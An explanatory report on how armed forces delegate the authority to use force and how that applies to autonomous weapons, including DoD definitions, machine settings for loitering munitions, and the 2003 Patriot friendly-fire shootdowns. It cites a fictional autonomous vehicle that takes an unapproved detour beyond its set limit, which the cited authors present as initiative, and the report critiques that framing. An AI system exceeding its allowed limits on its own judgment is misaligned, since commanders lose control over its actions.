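# Delegated military command and international commitments on human judgment over AI weapons

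## How armed forces delegate the authority to use force

Armed forces divide the authority to use force among many people. A government decides to fight and sets limits, senior commanders turn its aims into plans, and officers and soldiers further down decide most of what happens next, including whom to shoot at. Many Western forces have built a doctrine around this practice, called mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to subordinates. Software that recommends targets and weapons that can choose their own are now being introduced at several points in this chain of command.

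Governments have promised that people will stay in charge. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military AI, opens with a quotation from a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: “Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot.” Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly told a Senate committee, “We follow the law and humans make decisions,” CNN reported. Neither man specified which humans. A US Army division has more than ten thousand soldiers, and under Army doctrine many of them have a part in the decision. The law does not settle which of them must decide, either. It makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions and their consequences but, as CNN noted, places no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process. Cooper's statement would be true whether a general, a captain or a drone operator made the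 final decision, but each would be judging different things, on different information, perhaps weeks apart.

### Command and control

Soldiers usually speak of "command and control" together, and the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines them together as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces given to that commander. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), quoted at length in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), separates the two. It defines command by three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (deciding and leading). Control is a narrower authority over part of what another organisation does, mostly over how it carries out its orders. For example, an air-defence officer has control but not command of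 a neighbouring unit's gunners if the officer may tell them to hold their fire but cannot move them or give them a new task.

The distinction matters for diplomacy because the best-known phrase in the talks on autonomous weapons is “meaningful human control”. Hepworth and colleagues object that this phrase assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, and they propose replacing it with “meaningful human command”. Their objection has merit if “control” is used in the sense it has in military doctrine. But diplomats and campaigners mostly use the word in its everyday sense, which includes setting the purpose, place and duration of an attack, and on that reading much of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

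### Mission command

Histories of delegated command usually start with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, and later Helmuth von Moltke, concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Armies were also growing and moving faster over longer distances, so nobody could direct a whole battle from one place. According to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020), Moltke wanted commanders to work from general directives instead of detailed orders. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote this practice, called Auftragstaktik, into its drill regulations of 1888. The superior gave a goal, the resources and a time frame, and the subordinate planned the rest. Subordinates had to adapt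 to what they saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, later compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and in exchange gets wide freedom over how to do so.

The US Army gave its officers similar guidance in its 1905 field regulations: “An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate.” The German history that modern doctrine draws on may be idealised. A response published by the Australian Army Research Centre summarises the work of the historian David Stahel, who found that Prussian and German units understood Auftragstaktik in different ways, where they adopted it at all, and that it never had a golden age.

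The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all profess mission command, and NATO has made it the alliance's command philosophy. British doctrine calls for a style of command that “does not rely upon precise control”. For some years the US Army used “mission command” to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a set of equipment, which confused its officers. In 2019 it went back to “command and control” for the general activity and kept “mission command” for its preferred approach. The general in charge of the revision said in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the approach would stay. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force* announced command and control doctrine framed in the same terms. The Australian Defence Force shifted slightly the other way in its 2024 manual,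 from a single idea of mission command to “command on a spectrum”. The manual also added a discussion of accountability, to fill a gap found by an official inquiry into Australian soldiers' conduct in Afghanistan.

Hepworth and colleagues set out the principles of mission command largely from that Australian manual:

- mutual trust, which depends on competence at the task in hand;
- shared understanding of the problem, which the commander has a duty to create;
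- commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state (the Australian version adds the method), without which mission command is impossible;
- mission-style orders, which state what to do and leave open how;
- disciplined initiative, which is a duty and goes beyond mere permission;
- acceptance of risk, up to a level that the superior sets.

The US Army's introduction to its own manual has all of these too, and puts more weight on competence.

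The opposite approach is detailed command, in which the superior prescribes the method as well as the goal, and a subordinate whose plan has failed is supposed to ask for new orders. Western writers usually give Russia as the example. Under mission command, the superior delegates decisions as well as their execution. NATO's official definition can blur this contrast because it pairs centralised intent with "decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* sharply criticises the definition, arguing that if subordinates receive only the execution, mission command is an empty idea, because execution is decentralised in the Russian system as well.

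In practice, armed forces mix the two. Sjøgren and Nilsson, whom Hepworth and colleagues cite, found that Western militaries differ considerably in how they practise the doctrine they claim to share. Technology can also lead senior officers to step in even where they have formally delegated authority. Simonetti and Tripodi argue that commanders with live video from the battlefield are constantly tempted to intervene, and can end up directing their subordinates' moves instead of coaching them.

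### Rules of engagement and the law of war

Authority to decide how to carry out a mission does not automatically include authority to open fire. A company commander may be free to decide how to clear a village but still need a colonel's approval before anyone bombs it. Rules of engagement (ROE) are the directives in which a state or commander specifies when, where, against whom and with whose approval force may be used.

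People often confuse rules of engagement (ROE) with the law of war, the body of treaties and custom that protects civilians and limits weapons and methods. The law of war binds both sides, and no commander can waive it. Each side sets its own ROE, which reflect policy and diplomacy as well as law, can change overnight, and are often secret. ROE can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. For instance, the law lets a soldier attack an enemy tank almost anywhere on the battlefield, but a government worried about a neutral neighbour might forbid any shot within five kilometres of the border unless the defence minister agrees.

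US policy on autonomous weapons treats compliance with the law of war and with the rules of engagement (ROE) as separate duties. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the applicable ROE. The 2012 edition also referred to the commander's intent. Its definition of an "unintended engagement", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered damage beyond what was consistent with the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent. An attack can satisfy the first two and still conflict with the third. For example, destroying a bridge may be lawful and within the ROE even though the commander planned to send a brigade across it the next morning.

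### One strike, from the cabinet to the operator

A hypothetical case from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) is a good one to follow down the chain. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. Titles vary from one force to another, but in a Western army the decisions would fall roughly like this:

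| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Head of government and defence minister | Whether to fight, and for what; the ROE in outline; which targets they want to approve themselves |
| Theatre commander | The campaign plan; which ranks may approve which attacks; how many expected civilian deaths send a strike to a higher level |
| Brigade staff | Whether the images show enemy tanks; which possible targets reach the commander; what legal concerns to raise |
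| Brigade commander | The intent for the battle; whether to attack this formation, and with drones |
| Drone unit commander | How many drones to send, when, over what area and for how long |
| Operator | Whether to launch as ordered; whether to abort, if the radio link still works |

Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a particular target, and here the brigade commander holds it. Other officials approved the drone for service years earlier. The lowest level in the table also involves more people than the table shows. In *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine. They include the pilots, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides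 whether to engage.

Nobody listed in the table has clearly decided whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one if the tanks scatter while the swarm is in the air. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original target, and if the drones then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would bear responsibility.

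### What the machine may do

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so most writers use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, goes through the current text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do.

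A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or “specific target groups”, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will detect only the intended target.

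An autonomous weapon system is one that, “once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...”. Some of these systems are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. (The 2012 edition of the directive used “human-supervised”, which is still common.) Under the directive, supervised weapons still count as fully autonomous.

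The directive covers only weapon systems, so it excludes decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve. This large exclusion is growing in importance. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

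The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the term “specific target group”, which the 2023 edition was the first to define. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a type of tank does not. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the document. Just Security is less satisfied, because the Pentagon has not explained how tightly bound a group must be. This matters in the case of the scattered tanks. A drone sent against “that formation” is semi-autonomous, but the same drone running the same code is arguably autonomous if it searches the woods for anything that looks like a tank.

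A weapon's class can also depend on the policy for using it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and run a whole mission by itself. The company has advertised it as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in use. An outsider would need to know the rules for using such a weapon, as well as its technical capabilities, to classify it.

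These definitions may change because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

### Where the loop is drawn

The metaphor of a human and a loop matters more in public debate than the directive's classes. A human “in the loop” must act before the weapon fires, one “on the loop” watches and can stop it, and one “out of the loop” does neither. Just Security roughly matches “in the loop” to semi-autonomous weapons and “on the loop” to operator-supervised ones.

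"The loop" has no fixed boundary. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use the term to mean an algorithm's decision-making process. Military writers often mean Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which can describe a fighter pilot or an entire headquarters.

Whether the tank strike had a human in the loop depends on how much of the process the loop covers. If it covers only the last seconds of the drone's dive, there is probably no human in it, and by that definition most homing missiles never had one. If it runs from launch to impact, it includes the operator for as long as the radio link holds. If it starts with the first reconnaissance photograph, it also includes the brigade commander and staff. If it starts in the cabinet room, it includes everybody, as it would for a landmine,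 and by that definition every strike in history had a human in the loop.

Bondar and Mande argue that the lethal decision now happens in the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and chooses the moment to strike, rather than in “the thing that flies”. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This closes a real gap, though perhaps a smaller one than they intend. Taken literally, their wording would still exclude a program if a person approves its every recommendation, and they only predict that software will act without an operator “soon”. Elsewhere they write as if the definition would cover anything whose actions can lead to a kill.

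### Formal authority and the effective decision

Much of this confusion comes from treating formal authority and the effective decision as the same thing. Formal authority is the right, under orders and law, to make a decision. The effective decision is the act that in practice settles whether anyone fires, whoever holds formal authority. A rough test for finding it is to pick an act in the chain leading to a strike, imagine it going the other way while everyone after it behaves as usual, and ask whether the strike still happens.

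Long before AI, the person formally responsible for a decision to use force was not always the person who made it in practice. A legal adviser has no authority to approve or forbid an attack, but if the commander never overrules her, her advice effectively decides every doubtful case. A general who watches a video feed and telephones the captain has taken over the captain's decision without changing any orders. Mission command creates this separation deliberately by letting the subordinate on the spot decide while the superior who set the task remains accountable for the result.

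Software adds points at which the effective decision can be made unnoticed. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who must answer for the targets an AI system recommends. He had no hand in producing or checking the recommendations, can audit them only in part, and works “on a clock that closes in ninety seconds”. He keeps his formal authority, but if he would approve almost anything the system put at the top of the list, the effective decision came earlier, when the software ranked the targets or when somebody chose what it should rank highly. The time limit alone does not prove that commanders behave this way, so the question needs other evidence.

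The size of the staff matters too. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The other 1,980 presumably spent much of their time sorting and checking. But sorting rules out most possible targets, and a clerk who thought a photograph looked wrong could say so.

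In the tank strike, the brigade commander holds target engagement authority throughout. But the search area and time limit in a drone's software determine whether it may attack the last tank, which is parked under trees two kilometres from where the formation stood. A lieutenant may have entered those settings, or they may be the manufacturer's defaults, which nobody in the brigade chose.

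## Turning a commander's intent into machine settings

A captain who gets a vague order can ask the colonel what it means, or guess from experience of working for her, but a weapon has only its settings. Before launch, somebody has to turn the order into values that a program can use: what to attack, where, between what times, when to abort, and what to do if the radio link fails. Whoever does this makes choices that the commander may never have thought about, and it may be impossible to change them after launch.

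### Six hours at a river

Suppose a brigade is retreating to a ridge. Its commander orders one company to deny the enemy a bridge from 06:00 to 12:00, to give the last battalion time to reach the ridge. She wants the bridge left standing because the brigade hopes to come back over it.

A human captain can do this in many ways. He can mine the approach road, shell the far bank or park a wrecked lorry across the bridge. He can also put a few anti-tank teams where the enemy will see them, and if the enemy waits instead of trying to cross, he has carried out the order without firing.

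Now give the captain forty loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they detect a target and then dive into it, and let him run them without approving each target. The order would have to become something like this:

| Part of the order | Setting | What the setting misses |
|---|---|---|
| Let the last battalion reach the ridge | None | Whether the battalion has arrived early, or needs another hour |
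| Stop enemy forces | Target classes: tanks, armoured carriers, bridging vehicles; attack above a chosen confidence score | A crew trying to surrender; the brigade's own stragglers; infantry in civilian lorries |
| At the crossing | Area: a box 2 km by 1 km on the far bank | A ford 3 km upstream |
| For six hours | Time window: 06:00 to 12:00 | A ceasefire at 10:00 |
| Leave the bridge standing | No attacks within 50 m of it | An enemy column that stops there, safe from attack |
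| Unstated: use common sense | Abort conditions: an abort signal, or people on foot near the target | Any reason to stop that nobody listed |
| Unstated: stay in touch | Loss of contact: carry on, circle, return or crash harmlessly | Why the link failed |

The captain uses the purpose to choose the settings, but cannot enter the purpose itself as a setting. These munitions can only attack or refrain from attacking, so an order to deny the crossing becomes an order to destroy whatever approaches it.

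Area and time lose the least when turned into machine settings, because the commander already stated them as a place and a number of hours. But "six hours" was only her estimate of how long the battalion would need. If its last lorry reaches the ridge at 10:15, a human defender who hears the news can stop fighting, while the munitions will keep attacking until noon unless somebody sends the abort signal. If the battalion is late, the munitions will still stop at noon, leaving the road open.

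Target classes convey the commander's intent less well. She was thinking of enemy soldiers trying to cross, whereas a class describes what an object looks like to a sensor. The class therefore includes a tank driving away from the river, and one of the brigade's own tanks driving slowly back after breaking down in the night. Someone must also choose how high the confidence score has to be before the munitions attack. With a threshold of 70% rather than 95%, they will hit more tanks but also more farm machinery. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many mistaken attacks are acceptable in defending the crossing. The brigade commander probably has views on that, but people may not think to ask her because the threshold looks like a technical setting.

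No setting for loss of contact is neutral. If the munitions carry on after the link drops, enemy jamming cannot protect the tanks, but the brigade also cannot call off the attack for a ceasefire. If they return or crash, an enemy with a good jammer can open the crossing at will. The captain will therefore be tempted to let them carry on, even though nobody could then correct his other settings.

Software that accepts orders in ordinary language could take in the whole order, including its purpose. That would recover much of what the table leaves out, but the order's effect would be harder to check than a box on a map, where anyone can see what is permitted. Nobody can tell from the words "so that the last battalion can reach the ridge" what a program will do at 10:15.

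Armies have a similar problem with people, and they deal with it by making subordinates explain what they have understood and what they plan to do. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two kinds of meeting for this. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and outline their plan. In a back-brief, they go through the plan in detail, including routes, timings and risks. When a captain restates an order well, the colonel can draw on everything else she knows about him to predict what he will do. A program could also give a back-brief, but its fluent restatement would not support such a prediction unless somebody had tested how its restatements relate to its behaviour.

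### Who writes the settings, and when

The captain doesn't have to set everything himself. HCSS (2021), a think tank in The Hague, recommended that developers build core rules of engagement (ROE) and humanitarian-law principles into a system's design, and let the command add rules for each mission. At the river, the manufacturer might bar attacks on vehicles marked with a red cross, and the brigade would add the 50-metre limit around the bridge. This seems sensible, because protecting ambulances shouldn't depend on a captain's memory. But engineers would then fix some of the limits years earlier, without knowing the war in which the system would be used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, goes further and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service.

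*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023), a chapter by an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers the most developed proposal for writing the rest. Some machines act too fast for anyone to follow, some are too numerous, and some, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean, are too slow to hold anyone's attention. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide.

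To write the directive, the commander would simulate the mission with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down the fast parts and speed up the slow ones until people could judge each decision at a human pace. The directive would then list what the system may and may not do and which conditions trigger which action. The commander preparing it would sign it, and the next commander up would have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. After any loss of contact, the system would provide a record of what it had done. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, the weapon ought to have such a directive, but does not recommend any particular weapon.

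A team that had simulated the river battle twenty times would probably have found the ford and asked what should happen if the battalion got away early. But a retreating brigade may not have time for twenty simulations. The method suits missions that planners can anticipate, and Devitt's examples include searching for trapped miners and sending a torpedo to disable a ship. The medical comparison is also weak because patients sign for what will happen to their own bodies, while a commander signs for what will happen to other people who haven't agreed to it.

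### Mission command for machines

If settings lose so much of an order, mission command may not apply to machines. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020), a paper for the Association of the United States Army, started from the position that mission command was “solely meant for human-to-human” command. It then assessed the Army's seven principles of mission command one at a time. Viher (2020) reviewed the paper for a Croatian military journal and summarised its verdicts and reasons. In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the seven principles and were more favourable.

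| Principle | Does it fit machines? Bunker, 2020 | Bunker's reason | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can supply it | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A program can calculate the odds of each outcome | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Possible for logic, impossible for morals | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Works only for mathematically well-defined problems | Yes |
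| Mission orders | Yes and no | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | The same | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | An emotional bond that grows out of shared experience | No |

Bunker had two objections, one about machines' ability and one about their character. According to Viher, computers had so far beaten people only in tightly defined settings such as chess, go and poker, and their decisions became worse than human ones as problems grew more complex. Programs now handle loosely worded tasks that nobody would have given a machine in 2020, so the objection about ability is much weaker. In a passage quoted by AUSA, Bunker also wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, “nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice.” More capable software does not obviously answer this objection, because mission command may need a subordinate who has these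 qualities rather than one who only behaves as if he did.

Hepworth and colleagues base their revised verdicts largely on a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes with different balances of speed and concealment. The commander picks the middle one and orders the vehicle aloud to put concealment ahead of speed, report if the risk of detection rises, and send a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the trip by more than 5%. The vehicle later slows down to raise less dust, which lengthens the trip by 2 to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and the soldier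 reaches surgery.

From this, Hepworth and colleagues conclude that a machine can take the subordinate's place in mission command, and could even split its mission into parts and delegate those to other machines. They call this "meaningful human command", a phrase they credit to Devitt. But Devitt's own proposal is close to detailed command, because it has people work through the possible situations in advance and write down the permitted actions in more detail than they would ever give a human subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to handle situations that nobody wrote down.

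Their case has some obvious weaknesses. They wrote the story themselves, so the vehicle was always likely to do well. The vehicle is also an ambulance, so a bad decision might kill the patient, but it has no weapon to fire at anyone else. The "yes" for shared understanding is also hard to reconcile with their own survey of the research, in which they report that studies have measured shared understanding only on the human side and that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined it for the machine.

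### Trust, answerability and refusal

Mission command also depends on mutual trust, subordinates' accountability for their actions, and their freedom to depart from or refuse an order, all of which are difficult to program into a machine.

Hepworth and colleagues concede that the machine will never trust its commander, so they rely instead on the commander's confidence in the machine, earned through training, testing and certification. They think this one-way trust can be enough, provided the machine is reliable and people keep oversight. The machine's lack of trust may indeed matter little, because a drone has no career to protect. A captain, by contrast, won't take a reasonable gamble unless he believes the colonel will stand by him if it fails.

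A colonel who has watched a captain handle a dozen awkward situations has some grounds for expecting him to show good sense in the next one. Test results support the same expectation of a machine only if the next situation is like the ones in the tests. Soldiers may forget this. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training has made it give too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers begin to treat it like a military working dog.

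On answerability, they reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so there is also a chain of responsibility. They would hold the unit to account as a team, under existing military discipline and doctrine, and make the machine's decisions as open to review as a soldier's. This would help an investigator know where to look, though legal responsibility is a separate matter. It does less to influence behaviour beforehand. The captain at the river may hesitate because he knows he may have to explain civilian deaths on the far bank to a court. Logging what a munition does gives it no such reason to hesitate.

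Refusal is the hardest of the three for Hepworth and colleagues' proposal. Suppose that at 09:00 refugees fill the road to the bridge, with enemy tanks among them. Under mission command, the captain may hold fire and should tell the brigade that he cannot close the crossing this way. Hepworth and colleagues do not give their machine a right to refuse. They would match its constraints and preferences to the legal, ethical and doctrinal limits on the commander, and they present the unapproved detour as an example of disciplined initiative, much like what a commander would expect of a human team.

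The detour illustrates the difficulty better than the solution. The vehicle exceeded a limit when nobody could object, because it calculated that the purpose mattered more. This is welcome in an ambulance, but a munition built on the same principle might lose contact and then expand its search area by 7% to attack a tank that had just left it. If the munition can never exceed its limits, however, the commander is back to detailed command, with all the losses in the table.

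A partial solution is to let the machine depart from its orders by holding fire when something looks wrong, but never by attacking anything beyond the limits it was given. This would work reasonably well at the river, where missing a tank would delay the brigade somewhat. It would work much worse where holding fire can get people killed, such as when a missile is heading for a crowded base.

### Air defence

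Air and missile defence crews have faced that problem for decades. ARI lists several long-serving systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries. Hepworth and colleagues write that it would be difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful service, but this is true only if "fully autonomous" means something stricter than the US definition. Viher, who is generally sceptical of armed robots, accepts full autonomy for protecting ships and vehicles against missiles, where the threat is unmistakable and speed is critical.

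Armies began giving air-defence orders as settings long before they had computers to receive them. No general can rule on every aircraft on a radar screen, so the general sets a weapons control status for all the crews in an area. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at aircraft that it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything that it has not identified as friendly. The last two differ only when a crew cannot identify an aircraft, for example because its transponder has broken. The crew may then fire at it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

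The status sets what a crew may shoot at. A separate setting, the mode, determines whether a person has to act before a missile launches. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies objects and recommends targets, and an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the criteria unless the operator stops it. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as having “automated operations” with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Aegis gives a ship's captain finer choices. The crew writes rules, known as doctrine statements, about features such as a contact's speed, height, range and identity. The captain can use the rules only to flag contacts, or turn on a mode called Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at anything that matches them. A captain would want that mode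 if a dozen sea-skimming missiles were approaching and the crew had no time to discuss each one.

The automatic modes resemble an older naval practice called command by negation, in which a subordinate commander tells the superior what he is about to do and then does it unless the superior objects. This saves time and keeps a fleet working when radio contact is poor. Its weakness is that silence counts as consent, whatever the cause. An admiral who stays silent has usually at least heard the plan and had some minutes to consider it. The operator of a missile battery may have only seconds, and may be silent because he is confused or looking at another screen. In the ambulance story the link was dead, so the commander had no chance to object.

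### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. The Army has since changed the software and the training, but the shootdowns remain useful examples because official investigators and Army researchers studied their causes for years.

Patriot batteries had the task of stopping ballistic missiles, according to the public summary of an inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They had no assigned air-defence role, so their crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rules allowed a battery to fire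 at each of them. A ban on shooting at aircraft could not protect an aircraft that the system had classified as something else. The river munitions have the same flaw, because limiting them to tanks protects tractors only as long as the software can tell the two apart.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army Research Laboratory scientist Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties flown by coalition aircraft, the rate was about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. About 60 batteries were watching that traffic, and the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. There were so few enemy missiles to engage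 that two errors made up almost a fifth of all engagements.

The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the actual campaign brought nine missiles in 30 days. Other safeguards were weak too. The system that identifies friendly aircraft to radars performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone", with a poor link even to its own battalion headquarters.

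Hawley's team looked into how things had reached that point, at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, who was worried about his operators' “absolute trust in automation”. They found that:

- Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the warning never reached operator training.
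- After the Gulf War of 1991, in which Patriot had seemed to do well, its units adopted a culture of “trusting the system without question”.
- Training consisted largely of rote drills. The Army's own board of inquiry called the system “too lethal” for crews trained to so limited a standard.
- The air-defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the consoles.

An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other air traffic had weakened.

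The Board's summary does not state which mode each battery was in when it fired, but either way the crew had little left to decide. In automatic mode, they could only stop a launch, and they had seconds to overrule a computer they had learned to trust. In semi-automatic mode, an operator did approve the shot and could have declined, but Hawley's evidence suggests that another operator with the same training would probably have approved it too. Both aircraft would quite likely have come home if commanders had instead barred crews from firing at a lone, doubtful contact until someone had checked it against known flights. Commanders therefore made the effective decision when they chose a largely automatic way of operating and kept it for a campaign with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

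The choice was defensible. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage. Commanders were also worried about chemical warheads. A slower procedure would have put some of this protection at risk, though probably not much when missiles arrived one every few days. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and Hawley's team wanted soldiers to be the ultimate decision makers when a battery fired.

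*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, because it came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's emphasis on training and culture. The disagreement matters in practice because a commander can change the system's mode before a battle but cannot rewrite its code. The software and the way soldiers operated the system were probably both necessary causes, since the software produced the wrong classification and the soldiers' way of operating allowed the error to go uncorrected.

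Having a person decide each shot would not have fully solved the problem either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iran Air airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order himself during a skirmish with Iranian boats, relying on what his crew told him about the aircraft. *Machine Failing* also covers this case and again finds the software and the officials who procured it partly to blame.

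Hawley has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a later and more personal account, he wrote that he was less optimistic than he had once been about the safe use of automated and nearly autonomous systems.

### Counter-drone rules since 2025

Small drones have changed the problem because they are cheap, slow and numerous, and a suspicious one over a base in the United States may belong to a hobbyist. Until recently, the rules for American base commanders focused on the fence line and covered only certain kinds of facility. Some leaders were not sure which facilities qualified, according to a report described by Task & Purpose.

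New guidance, signed on December 8, 2025, moved much of the decision down to the base commander. The Pentagon said it gave commanders more authority and flexibility over the airspace above their installations. MeriTalk reported that commanders may now act beyond the fence and that they judge whether a drone is a threat from the “totality of circumstances”. Unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility now explicitly counts as a threat, so a commander may shoot down a drone that is only watching (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland*, says the department chose not to provide “overly prescriptive engagement criteria” because it wanted to trust the commander.

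This is a fairly pure form of mission command, and it makes sense for a human commander, but it is much harder to turn into machine settings. A fence line was a crude rule for people, yet it would have made an excellent setting because a program can compare a drone's position with a line on a map. No program has a setting for "the totality of circumstances", so if a base uses automated equipment to detect or stop drones, somebody has to replace that phrase with heights, distances and flight patterns. ExecutiveGov reported that the guidance tells commanders to issue local operating procedures within 60 days, and those procedures are the natural place to do this. Local staffs working under time pressure may therefore translate the same policy in many different ways.

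A second change concerns how quickly bases get the equipment. In a memorandum dated September 28, 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Anyone who turns down a request must explain why in writing to the counter-drone task force, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester informs Hegseth's office. A corrected version in November asked officials to record each delay or denial as a “risk of inaction”, according to Vincent.

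The memorandum covers approvals and doesn't change the rules on when to fire, but one provision is relevant to settings. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This avoids wasting time on reviewing identical systems, but it is unclear whether a lower confidence threshold or a wider search area counts as a material change, and Patriot's history suggests that officials could easily miss one. Hawley found that the Army gradually moved Patriot from manual control to supervised automation over 25 years, and that its training and procedures never caught up.

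## How rules of engagement move decisions up and down the chain

The Pentagon announced the counter-drone guidance of December 2025, which moved a decision down to base commanders. In wartime, armed forces usually make such changes out of public view, by changing a line in the rules of engagement (ROE) about who must approve what. Approval can pass from a general to a captain, or back again, while the weapons, software and soldiers stay the same.

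### Permissions from the top, restrictions from below

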